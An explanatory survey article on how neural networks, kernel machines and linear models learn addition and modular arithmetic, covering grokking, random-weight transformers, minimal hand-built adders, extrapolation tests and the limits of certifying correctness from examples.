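With *p* = 59, test accuracy stayed at chance for the first several rounds. Test error began to fall around round 10, and a few rounds later accuracy jumped to 100%. With *p* = 61, Mallinar and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With the quadratic kernel, accuracy and error on test sums stayed flat for the first eight rounds, then both improved sharply. The matrix, however, moved almost steadily towards its final striped pattern over the first ten rounds.

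The stripes are in the parts of *M* that link values of *a* to values of *b*. Mathematicians call such a block circulant: each row is a copy of the row above, shifted by one place, so the strength of a link depends only on the difference between the two values, wrapping round at *p*. (Mallinar and colleagues also use the word for blocks in which it depends on the sum.)

This pattern helps because of how a quadratic kernel with circulant blocks compares *a* + *b* with *a*′ + *b*′. It multiplies the link between *a* and *b*′ by the link between *a*′ and *b*, and the differences *a* − *b*′ and *a*′ − *b* are equal exactly when the two sums have the same answer. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 9 and 10 + 6 both give 4, and the differences 7 − 6 and 10 − 9 are both 1. For 7 + 9 and 10 + 8, which have different answers, the differences are 11 and 1.

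If the differences are equal, the kernel multiplies a link strength by itself. If the strengths are random numbers between 0 and 1, a strength times itself averages 1/3, while the product of two separate strengths averages 1/4. The kernel therefore tends to assign higher similarity to sums with the same answer, information the original kernel lacked.

If this explanation is right, almost any circulant pattern should work. Mallinar and colleagues tested this by filling circulant blocks with random numbers, transforming the inputs with these blocks, and training an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine, in which similarity falls off with distance. For *p* = 61, it did better than the RFM, which had to learn its features. The same transformation helped neural networks with one hidden layer. Trained on 17.5% of the pairs, they reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data,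 while networks with plain one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

For multiplication, the learned matrix showed no obvious pattern until the researchers reordered the numbers as successive powers of one number. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so in this order multiplication becomes addition and the stripes appear. Someone who didn't know this number theory could easily have concluded that the features had no structure.

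RFM's success does not contradict the lower bound. Mohamadi and colleagues define a kernel method as one that picks its kernel before it has data, and point out that otherwise every learning algorithm would count as one. An RFM meets this definition only in its first round, when *M* is still the identity, and in that round it got almost no test sums right. After that, its kernel depends on the training sums. The quadratic network and the RFM, both shallow, learn modular addition because they can change their features.

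Fixed features can also work if they suit the task. The random circulant kernel is fixed before training, but its designers built the circular order of the numbers into it, so it doesn't treat all labels alike. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) give a more extreme example in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*. They prove that infinitely wide networks, which behave as a fixed kernel, can learn to add binary numbers exactly with high probability if one averages enough of them. For ten-bit numbers, 40 training examples are enough.

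Each of those examples, however, gives the rule for a small block of bits, such as the two bits in one column, rather than a whole sum. A loop then applies the trained model repeatedly, rounding its output each time. The researchers had already broken addition into columns and carries, so the model only had to learn what to do at each step. If a kernel baseline adds correctly, it is therefore worth checking how much its inputs and kernel already contain about the order of the numbers or the steps of the sum.

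Learning features does not guarantee success either. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studies RFMs on addition modulo 29 and finds that success depends on which sums are in the training set as well as how many. In one run, the training set contained every pair except those that a particular reflection leaves unchanged, and the learned features took on that reflection's symmetry. The paper concludes that an RFM can generalise only if the training set breaks such symmetries. For a different learning problem, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves a lower bound that applies to regularised RFMs as well as plain kernels, so learning features this way doesn't overcome every weakness of kernel machines.

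The two groups disagree about why test accuracy rises so late. Mallinar and colleagues object that an RFM groks even though its features improve from the first rounds. In their neural networks, too, most measures of feature learning began to improve early. Their results show that grokking does not require a late switch from fixed to learned features, but such a switch may still explain the delay in Mohamadi and colleagues' networks. Those networks had almost no regularisation, whereas Mallinar and colleagues used a different optimiser and strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step.

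### Is grokking itself evidence of learning?

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows that linear regression can also produce the late jump in test accuracy known as grokking, so the jump alone is not evidence that a network has learned arithmetic. In the experiments, a linear "teacher" with random weights computes answers for random inputs, each with 1,000 entries, and a linear "student" learns to reproduce them by gradient descent. The student counts as right on an example if its squared error is below a threshold *ε*.

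The student's test loss, its average squared error on new inputs, depends on how far its weights are from the teacher's. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so an error in any direction counts equally. In a finite training set, by contrast, the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If *ν* is their variance in one direction, gradient descent with learning rate *η* shrinks the squared weight error in that direction as exp(−4*ηνt*), where *t* is the number of steps. With both losses starting at about 1, averaging over all directions gives

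test loss = average of exp(−4*ηνt*)

training loss = average of *ν* exp(−4*ηνt*)

Directions with small *ν* therefore cause trouble in two ways. The student corrects its errors there slowly, and those errors barely affect the training loss. Late in training, the direction with the smallest *ν* dominates both averages. For large random datasets, that smallest value is (1 − √*λ*)², where *λ* is the number of input entries divided by the number of training examples. From then on, both losses fall at the same exponential rate, but the training loss is smaller by a factor of (1 − √*λ*)². The test loss reaches any given level later, and the delay is the time it takes to fall by that factor:

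delay = ln(1/(1 − √*λ*)) / (2*η*(1 − √*λ*)²)

Measured by accuracy, this lag looks like a change of ability. The errors follow a normal distribution, so 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of zero. Accuracy therefore reaches 95% when the loss falls to *ε*/4, which happens first on the training data. The table shows the resulting delay for *η* = 0.01. The formula assumes a very small *ε*, so the last row gives the delay found by solving the loss equations at *ε* = 0.001, the value Levi and colleagues used in these experiments.

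| | *λ* = 0.1 | *λ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, for 1,000 input entries | 10,000 | 1,111 |
| Smallest *ν* | 0.468 | 0.0026 |
| Delay from the formula | 41 steps | 56,400 steps |
| Delay at *ε* = 0.001 | 23 steps | 20,500 steps |

The student uses the same method in both columns and eventually generalises perfectly in both. The only difference is that it has fewer examples in the second. The test loss falls throughout the delay, and nothing happens to the student when the loss crosses the threshold. Levi and colleagues therefore call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". (If there are fewer examples than input entries, some directions have *ν* = 0, and the student never learns them.)

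*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) gives a full proof of grokking in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model has more weights than training examples, so the examples determine only part of its weights. Gradient descent soon fits that part. The rest has no effect on the training answers, so only weight decay changes it, slowly shrinking it from its random starting values. Until it has shrunk, it adds errors to the model's answers on new inputs. The delay between fitting the examples and answering new inputs well is inversely proportional to the weight decay, so reducing the weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long.

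The proof even covers the case where the right answer is always zero. In that case, with Xu and colleagues' default learning rate of 1 and weight decay of 0.0001, the test error from the undetermined weights takes about 23,000 steps to fall by a factor of 100. With a tenth of the weight decay, it takes about 230,000. Xu and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with one hidden layer to output zero, and it grokked too, even though there was no rule to learn and training only had to remove the random starting weights.

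Other simple models grok under particular conditions. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in Gaussian processes, a probabilistic kind of kernel machine, with ordinary starting values. Linear regression needed a contrived set-up with two training points, three irrelevant extra inputs, and starting weights of 0.9 on each irrelevant input but only 0.0005 on the useful one. Neither model grokked without a penalty on complexity, but this can't be a general requirement, because the student models of Levi and colleagues grokked without one.

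Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) studied logistic regression on two noisy clusters of points in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*. The delay before the model generalised became very long when the number of input dimensions was just under half the number of training examples. Above half, the model can use the noise to separate the training examples, and it never generalises perfectly. Just below half, it follows the overfitted solution for a long time before it turns towards the right one. The test loss is also non-monotonic in this case, so the delay is more than an effect of how one measures accuracy.

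None of this explains how a model learns modular addition. In the linear examples, a weighted sum of the inputs could give the right answers from the beginning, and training only had to find the weights. No such sum exists for modular addition. The timing of the jump is therefore weak evidence of learning. High accuracy on unseen modular sums is stronger evidence, because neither a linear model nor a kernel with interchangeable labels can achieve it.

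The accuracy threshold doesn't explain the delay in RFMs either, because their test loss, which has no threshold, also stayed flat for eight rounds before it fell. Thresholds may matter more when researchers vary the amount of data. With *p* = 97, Mallinar and colleagues found that final test accuracy jumped once the training set contained about 25% of the pairs, while test loss fell gradually as they added data.

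For neural networks, part of the explanation is still unproven. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network that behaves like a fixed kernel can't reach a low squared error on modular addition if it has too few examples, and that networks with small enough weights generalise. They show only by experiment that gradient descent takes a network from the first state to the second. Xu and colleagues point out this gap and list a complete proof of grokking through such a transition as an open problem.

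## How much of the ability comes from the architecture and not from training?

Experimenters can train only the outermost parts of a transformer, leaving its inner layers at their random starting weights, to test whether it struggles to learn modular addition from examples as a model with fixed features does. The result depends a great deal on which outer parts they train.

### Transformers with random inner layers

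A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The inner layers process these vectors, and an output layer then scores the possible next tokens. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings, the position vectors and the output layer, and left the inner layers random. For 10-digit addition, they trained about 104,000 weights and left 25.2 million untrained.

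"Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers" compares two explanations of why transformers are good at tasks such as addition. The architecture might make addition easy to learn, or the random weights might already compute something like addition before training, which the right inputs could bring out. The paper uses seven tasks. Two are arithmetic, and the others are looking up an item in a list, checking whether parentheses balance, memorising random associations, writing simple stories, and imitating another random transformer.

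The modular task used *p* = 199, which gives 39,601 pairs, and 95% of them went into the training set. The other arithmetic task was to add two 10-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order. The table gives the median accuracy on test sums across ten random starts. Width is the length of the vectors inside the network.

| What they trained | Width | Modular addition | 10-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
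| Everything | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |
| Everything | 16 | 97.2% | 67.5% |
| Embeddings, positions and output layer | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |
| Embeddings, positions and output layer | 16 | 1.3% | 26.6% |
| Embeddings and output layer | 1,024 | 100% | 48.5% |
| Embeddings and positions | 1,024 | 1.2% | 100% |
| Output layer only | 1,024 | 0.4% | 27.3% |

With random inner layers, the wide networks did both tasks perfectly and the narrow ones failed. Narrow networks did much better when all their weights were trained, so random layers can replace trained ones only if there are far more of them to draw on. (The scores of about 27% on 10-digit addition probably reflect no ability to add. A network whose attention gave every earlier token the same weight got 26.4%.)

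The last row of the table is a linear baseline, in which only the output layer is trained. The network converts each pair into 1,024 fixed random features, and training adjusts the weights used to sum them. This classifier got 47.9% of the training pairs right but only 0.4% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 0.5%. It had memorised some of the training pairs, using an output layer with 199 × 1,024 = 203,776 weights at *p* = 199, more than five for each training pair.

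The failure occurs because 1,024 random features cover only 1,024 of the table's 39,601 dimensions and have no tendency to align with modular addition. The output layer also can't multiply features together to create more. A lack of examples can't explain the failure, because the training set contained nearly the whole table.

Training the embeddings and position vectors without the output layer was enough for 10-digit addition. On modular addition, it reached 68.3% accuracy on the training pairs and almost zero on the test pairs. One likely reason is that modular addition has 199 possible answers, and a random output layer puts them in no useful order. For 10-digit addition, the output layer only has to tell apart ten digits and an end marker. The position vectors mattered for 10-digit addition, where a network has to pair up the digits of each column.

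### Is a trained embedding only an encoding?

Zhong and Andreas treat the trained embeddings as a choice of encoding. They argue that the random network "can already perform the target task" once someone finds the right way to encode the inputs and read the outputs.

The random layers seem to deserve some credit, because they must supply the nonlinear step that combines *a* and *b*. Each embedding belongs to a single number, so it can't contain the answer for a pair. Without the random layers, the trained parts could only add the two embeddings and take weighted sums. This is equivalent to a linear classifier with one-hot inputs, and no such classifier gets the whole modular table right.

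Embeddings are also poor at storing a table of answers. In the memorisation task, networks of width 128 had to learn 262,144 random associations, each linking a pair of numbers to a third. Fully trained networks learned 80.5% of them, while those with random inner layers learned only 4.5%.

However, the random layers contain no information about the order of the numbers, so they represent 57 as no more similar to 58 than to 130. The network has to learn that order in training, and after training on modular addition, the embeddings did form circles. Fixed kernels can't learn features this way, but Mallinar and colleagues showed that even a fixed Gaussian kernel can do modular addition once the inputs have a suitable circular structure.

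*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) shows that a small, weak network can learn a useful embedding for modular addition before it generalises well. A larger network given that embedding learns faster.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that almost every one-layer attention network with entirely random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions as closely as one likes. The network only needs a suitable soft prompt, which is a sequence of chosen vectors that precedes the input. This result makes it still harder to credit the random layers with the ability.

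In Hsu and Lai's proof, the prompt stores the function. Attention outputs a weighted average, and the weights depend on how well each prompt vector matches the input. Hsu and Lai solve linear equations for prompt vectors that make these weights fall off with distance, as in a Gaussian kernel. Each prompt vector acts as a stored example with a known answer, and the network averages the answers of the nearest examples. More accuracy requires a longer prompt. It would be odd to say that the random network could already compute the function, because the same network would compute any other function in the class with a different prompt.

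Zhong and Andreas's embeddings are more restricted, with one per number rather than one per example. Still, all their wide random networks learned to add once training had fitted new embeddings to each, so it is unlikely that any particular set of random weights contained an adder. It seems fairest to credit the random layers with a general ability to combine inputs nonlinearly, and training with what is specific to arithmetic.

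Random layers are not always enough for arithmetic. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen random layers with six frozen layers from Gemma, a pretrained language model from Google. On an addition task where lower scores are better, the random layers scored 0.38 and the Gemma layers scored 0.21. A recurrent network with the same number of trainable weights also beat the random layers.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) replaced a transformer's attention with a fixed random mixture of the positions, which didn't depend on the tokens, and trained the other layers. These networks reached 100% on 10-digit addition and on addition modulo 599, but only 11% on a retrieval task that requires looking up a value by its label. So a network doesn't have to learn where to attend in order to add, as long as its other layers can learn to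 use the fixed mixture.

The random mixture worked far better than the equal weights, which scored 26.4% in Zhong and Andreas's experiment. Equal weights make it hard to tell which position each digit came from, and random weights preserve that information because they differ between positions. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this may not explain the whole gap.

### Why the random layers have to be wide

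Zhong and Andreas call their explanation for these results subspace selection. In a network of width 1,024, the activations are points in a 1,024-dimensional space, and random layers transform different parts of this space in different ways. Training adjusts the embeddings to keep the activations within a subspace of a few dimensions where the layers happen to do something useful. A wider network has more such subspaces, so it is easier to find one that works.

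In the random networks trained on modular addition, the ten directions with the most variation accounted for 73% of the variation in the activations at the embeddings and 45% after the second layer. If the variation were spread evenly, they would account for about 1%. The ten most variable individual units accounted for only about 3%, so the networks weren't relying on just a few units.

These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it, because fully trained networks also use few dimensions. On 10-digit addition, the trained networks used fewer than the random ones after the first layer, with ten directions accounting for 87% of the variation, compared with 73% in the random networks. Dong and colleagues suggest that part of the effect comes from the random layers, which tend to make the representations of different inputs more similar.

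Zhong and Andreas's imitation task is a better test. They trained only the outer parts of a random transformer to copy the outputs of smaller random transformers. The errors rose sharply as the width of the smaller transformers went from 12 to 16 to 32, so random layers may be able to imitate only computations that need few dimensions.

Arithmetic needs few dimensions. Zhong and Andreas describe a construction for modular addition that needs at most six, and one for 10-digit addition whose width doesn't grow with the length of the numbers. Language needs many more. A network of width 512 with random layers predicted the next word of simple stories only about as well as a fully trained network of width 32. Success with random layers therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

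### How a five-parameter transformer adds

Zhong and Andreas used a standard architecture that was not designed for addition. Designers can contribute much more to a network's ability by building it around the task. The challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add, which Papailiopoulos calls AdderBoard, shows how large that contribution can be.

The rules ban surrounding code that does the sum. They also require the model to use attention and produce the answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back in as input. The model's own code may not loop over digits or keep a variable for the carry, and the code that runs the model must work unchanged for a different task with different weights. To qualify, a model must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, but very few of those sums contain long chains of carries.

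The challenge grew out of an experiment in which two AI coding agents trained models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest listed models had 62 parameters with trained weights and 10 with hand-set weights. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) had already reported a smaller trained model, with 57 parameters, in March. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-set model with five parameters. An AI agent designed it in eight minutes, and it got all 10,010 sums right on each of three test sets.

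The five-parameter model is small enough to follow completely. It receives each number with the units digit first and a 0 at the end. The answer's digits follow in the same order, so digits from the same column are always 11 places apart. The position signal is a wave that repeats every 11 places, so digits in the same column get the same signal. The model writes each new digit in three steps.

1. **Aligning the digits.** One part of the attention layer, called a head, finds the two input digits in the column that comes next. It averages them, and a weight of 2 turns the average into their sum.
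2. **Finding the carry.** A second head looks at the previous column, where it finds two input digits with sum *s* and the answer digit *o* that the model has already written. It computes (*s* − *o*)/3. If the column produced a carry, *s* − *o* is 10, or 9 if a carry also came in. Otherwise it is 0 or −1. A threshold at 1.5 separates 3 and 3.33 from 0 and −0.33.
3. **Writing the digit.** The model represents the column's total, including the carry, as an angle, with 36° for each unit. The score for each digit *k* is the cosine of the difference between this angle and *k* × 36°. Ten units make a full circle, so a total of 12 points in the same direction as 2.

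For 47 + 85, the units add up to 12, and the model writes 2. In the next column, the second head computes *s* − *o* = 12 − 2 = 10, so there is a carry. The tens add up to 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, and the model writes 3. Next, *s* − *o* = 12 − 3 = 9, so there is another carry. The hundreds digits are both 0, so the model writes the carried 1. In the usual order, the answer is 132 with leading zeros.

The model computes whether there was a carry by comparing the previous column's digits with the digit it output for them, so it never stores the carry. The circle handles the wrap-around at 10, which a linear classifier can't do. Apart from the weight of 2, the model's parameters are the 36° step, the threshold, and two numbers that set how sharp the attention and the threshold are.

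### Being able to represent addition and being able to learn it

Hand-set weights like these prove that the architecture can represent addition, and that a transformer can add without being large or having seen any examples. They don't show whether training would find these weights, or any others that work.

Some hand-set solutions look very hard to learn. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a 36-parameter entry that uses attention to compute a running total. It weights each digit by its power of ten and subtracts the answer digits already written. Storing this total takes at least 11 decimal digits of precision, which is more than the number formats normally used to train networks provide. The entry's builder doubts that training could find this solution, partly because its very large output scores would make training unstable.

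Liu met a similar difficulty in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (February 2026). Liu replaced attention with a layer that combines three neighbouring columns, and calculated that about ten parameters would be enough to reach the contest's 99% threshold. The three columns need weights in the ratio 1:10:100, but weights of such different sizes are hard to find by training, and some hidden units can get stuck at zero. The network that did learn to add had 181 parameters, and its weights were in roughly that ratio.

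Whether training succeeds also depends on the examples. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so Zarechnev and Claude used sums with many carries for up to 80% of the early training examples, then gradually phased them out. All three random starts succeeded with a 74-parameter version of their model, compared with only about one in ten with an earlier recipe and 75 parameters. For the 57-parameter model, they list only one random start that works.

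They compare their 57-parameter model with hand-set models of 36 to 40 parameters, and attribute the difference to not knowing the solution in advance. At the time, the ratio to a 40-parameter model was 1.43. Against the five-parameter model, it is more than 11, although their own model hasn't changed. The ratio depends on how parameters are counted and how hard people have searched for small models of each kind, so it isn't a fixed measure of how many more parameters learning requires.

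### What the parameter count leaves out

The design of the five-parameter model contains knowledge of addition that its five parameters don't. Its designer, an AI agent, chose a wave that repeats every 11 places because each number takes up 11 places, and set one head to look one column ahead of the other. The cosine in the last step builds in the circle. AdderBoard doesn't count fixed position signals as parameters, so the wave doesn't add to the total. Ganesan confirmed that the model gets every sum wrong if random values replace its weights. The weights are therefore necessary, but most of the mechanism is outside them.

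In a later session, Ganesan's agents cut the parameter count from five to one in two and a half minutes by writing four of the weights into the code as constants. The model still added correctly because its computation had not changed. The agents pointed out that a reviewer might regard the constants as hidden weights, and under a stricter count the total was five again.

Parameter counts can vary just as much when no one is trying to exploit the rules. The builder of the 36-parameter model gets 95 parameters by counting every non-zero weight, and 36 by leaving out identity matrices, which pass their inputs on unchanged.

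Trained models have the same problem. MicroAdder shows how designers can build what one network learns into the next. In a 74-parameter version, training determined the size and shape of the position signal, and the learned values were close to a simple wave with a size of 3.56. Zarechnev and Claude then fixed the size at 3.5, along with the signal's other values, and stopped counting them as parameters. They also required the digits to be evenly spaced on a circular arc, which takes three parameters instead of the 20 in a free embedding table. Training still set all 57 remaining parameters from random starting values, but the network no longer had to learn the position signal or that the digits belong on an arc.

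A second contest, from the investment firm Paradigm, uses a broader parameter count. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, the total includes frozen parameters and most stored constants, so it would include a table of fixed position signals. But entrants still choose how to turn the two numbers into tokens. They can put the units digit first or add a zero after each number without adding a parameter.

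## Can test accuracy show that a network has learned to add?

AdderBoard accepts a model as an adder based on its answers to 10,000 random ten-digit sums. One objection to such tests is that the test sums may be too similar to the training sums. A network that has learned to add should also be able to add numbers larger than any in its training set.

### Numbers outside the training range

*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* shows that ordinary networks fail this test even when they only have to repeat a number. The networks were trained on numbers from −5 to 5 and tested on whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. Always answering zero would give an average error of 500 on the tested range. Networks built from tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, had an average error of 494. The average error was 84 for networks built from units that replace negative values with zero, and below 0.0001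 for networks with no nonlinear function.

The paper's remedy is a layer called the neural accumulator. It is a linear layer with no constant term, and each weight is the product of two functions, one that levels off at −1 and 1 and one that levels off at 0 and 1. This design favours weights near −1, 0 or 1, so that the layer adds or subtracts its inputs instead of rescaling them. The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) combines this accumulator with a second one that works on logarithms, which lets it multiply and divide. A gate selects between the two. The hope was that a network would find the exact operation, which works equally well for numbers of any size.

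In the main test, a network receives 100 numbers, adds up two fixed groups of them, and combines the two totals with one operation. The paper reports each network's error outside the training range as a percentage of an untrained network's error. On addition, the accumulator scored 0.0 and an ordinary network 42.6, but a plain linear model also scored 0.0. The new components did something a weighted sum could not only on operations such as multiplication, where the linear model scored 29.5 and the NALU 0.0. Success outside the training range is good evidence that a model has found a general rule, but that rule may still be a weighted sum.

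Average error is also a poor measure of whether a model has found an exact operation. Another ordinary network in the same comparison scored 0.0 on addition, although its mean squared error was 0.0225, meaning its answers were typically off by about 0.15. In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) argue that an arithmetic solution is either right or wrong, and they replace the average with a success threshold. They train on inputs between 1 and 2 and test on inputs between 2 and 6. A run succeeds if its squared error is below that of a correct solution whose weights for forming the two totals are each off by 0.00001. For addition, this allows an error of about 0.004 in answers of about 200.

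They then repeat the training from many random starting points, because a single good run doesn't show how reliably a network learns. The table gives the share of 100 runs that succeeded. The last row comes from *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020), which introduces simpler units that limit the weights directly and penalise weights that fall between whole numbers.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
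|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers | 100% | 7% | – |
| Accumulators | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| NALU | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Units from 2020 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The linear model's 7% on subtraction is surprising, since the model can represent subtraction exactly and scored 0.0 by the older measure. This may be partly because the threshold is much stricter for subtraction, where small errors in the two totals largely cancel. But the accumulators met the same threshold every time. A baseline that can represent an operation exactly can still fail if training doesn't find the right weights.

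Passing a strict test doesn't guarantee that a network works as its designers intended, either. Madsen and Johansen trained networks to read handwritten digits and multiply them. They found that the part that reads the digits could, for example, output 81 for a 9, and the multiplication unit could turn the 81 back into a 9 by computing 0.1 × 81 + 0.9. They write that such a network solves the problem "but not in the intended way", and they added a penalty to prevent this.

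Some tasks have no numbers outside the training range, such as modular addition, which has only *p*² possible pairs of inputs. When a transformer reads digits, a longer number may need position vectors that training never adjusted, so the network could fail for a reason that has little to do with adding.

### Does a small language model add by regression?

Maltoni and Ferrara tested generalisation by holding back some sums from training. Their main network, a transformer with about 701,000 parameters, adds binary numbers from 0 to 127, which makes 16,384 possible sums. It reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, units first. When they held back a random quarter of the sums, the network learned to answer those almost perfectly in fewer than 50 passes through the training data. In a control with random answers, it had memorised only 87.8% of the training set after 1,000 passes. They conclude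 that the network solves real sums by computing them.

The network could use the column method, with a small table for adding two digits and a carry. Maltoni and Ferrara think it more likely that the network converts the digits into internal quantities, adds these by regression, and converts the result back into digits. Regression tends to do badly on regions of values missing from the training data. They therefore expected accuracy to fall more when training left out a region of values than when it left out a region of digit strings.

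Each hole contained 4,096 withheld sums. The hole in the values contained every sum in which both numbers were between 32 and 95. The hole in the digit strings contained the sums whose digits were most similar to those of 1010101 and 0101010. The network got 100% of the sums in the digit hole right, but only 93.7% of those in the value hole. A second network, a small version of nanoGPT, got 100% right in the digit hole and 82.0% in the value hole.

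These results fit the regression hypothesis but don't distinguish it well from methods that work on digits, because the value hole also removes combinations of digits. In seven-digit binary, the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those that begin with 01 or 10, so the value hole removes 4 of the 16 ways to fill the two leading columns of a sum. With the digit hole, every way to fill any two neighbouring columns, including the leading two, still occurs in at least 176 training sums. A network that looked up answers two columns at a time would therefore also do worse in the value hole, even if it didn't represent any values.

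The value hole is also a problem for the regression hypothesis. It lies in the middle of the table. Every total still occurs in training, and so does every number from 0 to 127, unlike the numbers that Lee and colleagues withheld. A linear regression on the two values would fill the hole perfectly. If the network is using regression, it must be a more flexible kind that can go wrong between the regions covered in training.

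The result does count against an exact column method. Even with the value hole, the training sums include every pair of digits in every column, both with and without an incoming carry (except in the units column, which never receives one), so a network that had learned the school method would have seen every case it needed.

Maltoni and Ferrara also looked at the network's activations. In the third of the six layers that produce the answer, the distances between activations closely followed the differences in value between the answers, with a correlation of 0.89. In the last layer they followed the differences in digits instead, with a correlation of 0.96. A linear probe could read the total from the third layer with a typical error of 0.28. Removing the directions that the probe relied on reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to 0.13%, while removing the same number of random directions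 did not lower it.

This is evidence that the network depends on something closely tied to the total, but every method of adding produces the total. A binary number's value is also a weighted sum of its digits, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, so a linear probe could read the value from a layer that held the digits separately.

### What 10,000 correct sums leave open

Numbers with up to ten decimal digits form 10²⁰ pairs, so a test can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a network gets 10,000 random pairs right. If its true error rate were *q*, the probability of this would be (1 − *q*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.0003. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network is wrong on at most about 0.03% of pairs, which still allows about 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong answers.

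Those errors could all involve long carries, the hardest part of addition. A carry that starts in the units column runs through all ten columns if the units add up to at least 10 and each of the other nine columns adds up to exactly 9. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to at least 10 and 10 add up to exactly 9, so the probability of such a carry is 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or about 4.5 in 10 billion. One example is 1,234,567,895 + 8,765,432,107 = 10,000,000,002. There are 45 billion such sums, but a random test of 10,000 sums has only about one chance in 220,000 of including any.

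Random tests can also miss less extreme faults. Suppose a network loses any carry that has to pass through five columns in a row. It would be wrong on about 0.002% of random pairs, so it would get a perfect score on 10,000 of them about four times in five. A network that lost carries after three columns would be wrong on about 0.3% of pairs, which would still meet AdderBoard's 99% accuracy threshold. Testers can deliberately include sums with long carries, but this only catches faults they have thought of.

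### How many examples would rule out every fault?

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study this question in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, using what they call certificates. A certificate is a set of inputs with known answers, such that any model from a given class that gets them all right must be right on every possible input.

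The number of correct answers needed to prove that a model adds depends on the class of models as well as on the task. Three suitable sums are enough if the model is a linear regression on magnitudes, but if it could be any function, every sum in the table has to be tested.

Their sharpest theorem is about threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a circuit with two or more layers computes a function. If the class also includes circuits with just one more gate and no more layers, the only certificate for that function is the full table.

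To prove this, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis construct rival circuits that are each wrong in only one part of the table. They choose *t* of the *n* input bits, which can take 2^*t* patterns of values. The inputs that share a pattern form a trigger block. For each block, they build a rival that matches the correct circuit everywhere else but gives the same answer throughout the block, and that answer is wrong for at least half of the block's inputs.

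A rival needs only one extra gate, which detects inputs in the block. To detect the pattern 101, for instance, the gate checks whether *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ is at least 2, which is true for no other pattern. When the gate switches on, its very large weight on the output overrides the rest of the circuit. The blocks don't overlap, so each test example can rule out at most one rival, and a certificate needs at least 2^*t* examples. If *t* equals *n*, each block is a single input and the certificate must contain every input.

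Allowing one more gate can greatly increase the number of examples needed to identify a function. For example, one function of ten binary inputs gives 1 if exactly one input is 1 or if all of them are. It needs two gates, and 67 examples are enough to distinguish it from every other function that two-gate circuits can compute. If three-gate circuits with two layers are allowed, it takes all 1,024 possible inputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for an idealised kind of transformer. There, the alternative transformers need one extra attention head and six extra numbers at each position.

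Allowing errors helps only if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs. A manageable number of examples can then be enough, but the number of allowed errors grows exponentially with the length of the input. If that number may grow only as a power of the length, the certificate again needs exponentially many examples.

### Does training produce such rivals?

One could object that nobody expects training to produce a network with a special gate that spoils one block of sums. The theorem describes which networks a class of models contains, but training may tend to produce only a small, well-behaved subset of them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether this tendency makes certification easier, but they also trained real networks to see what faults remained.

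The networks were transformers with about 205,000 parameters, trained to judge whether a proposed binary sum was correct. For each pair of numbers, the examples were the correct total and every version of it with one digit changed. Training also used the correct digits, column totals and carries as extra targets. A network qualified if it made no errors on two fixed checks, each covering up to 20,000 pairs. For each number length, the researchers then tested 150 qualified networks on a quarter of all possible pairs, which they had kept out of training.

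| | 8 digits | 10 digits | 12 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
| Networks with errors, out of 150 | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Median number of errors in those networks | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Largest number of errors | 2 | 29 | 292 |

So training can produce networks that pass large checks but are still wrong somewhere. The rise in the number of faulty networks is partly to be expected, because the table grows 256-fold from 8 to 12 digits while the checks hardly grow. At 10 digits, a tester drawing examples at random would need 3,010,601 of them, or 96% of the test set, to have a 95% chance of exposing all ten faulty networks.

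Back de Luca and Fountoulakis stress that the networks mostly failed on different inputs, as the rivals in the proof do. At 10 digits, no two faulty networks shared an error, and at 12 digits, 40 of the 44 had no errors in common. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten networks made only 72 different errors among more than three million examples. So few errors would almost never coincide even if they were randomly distributed.

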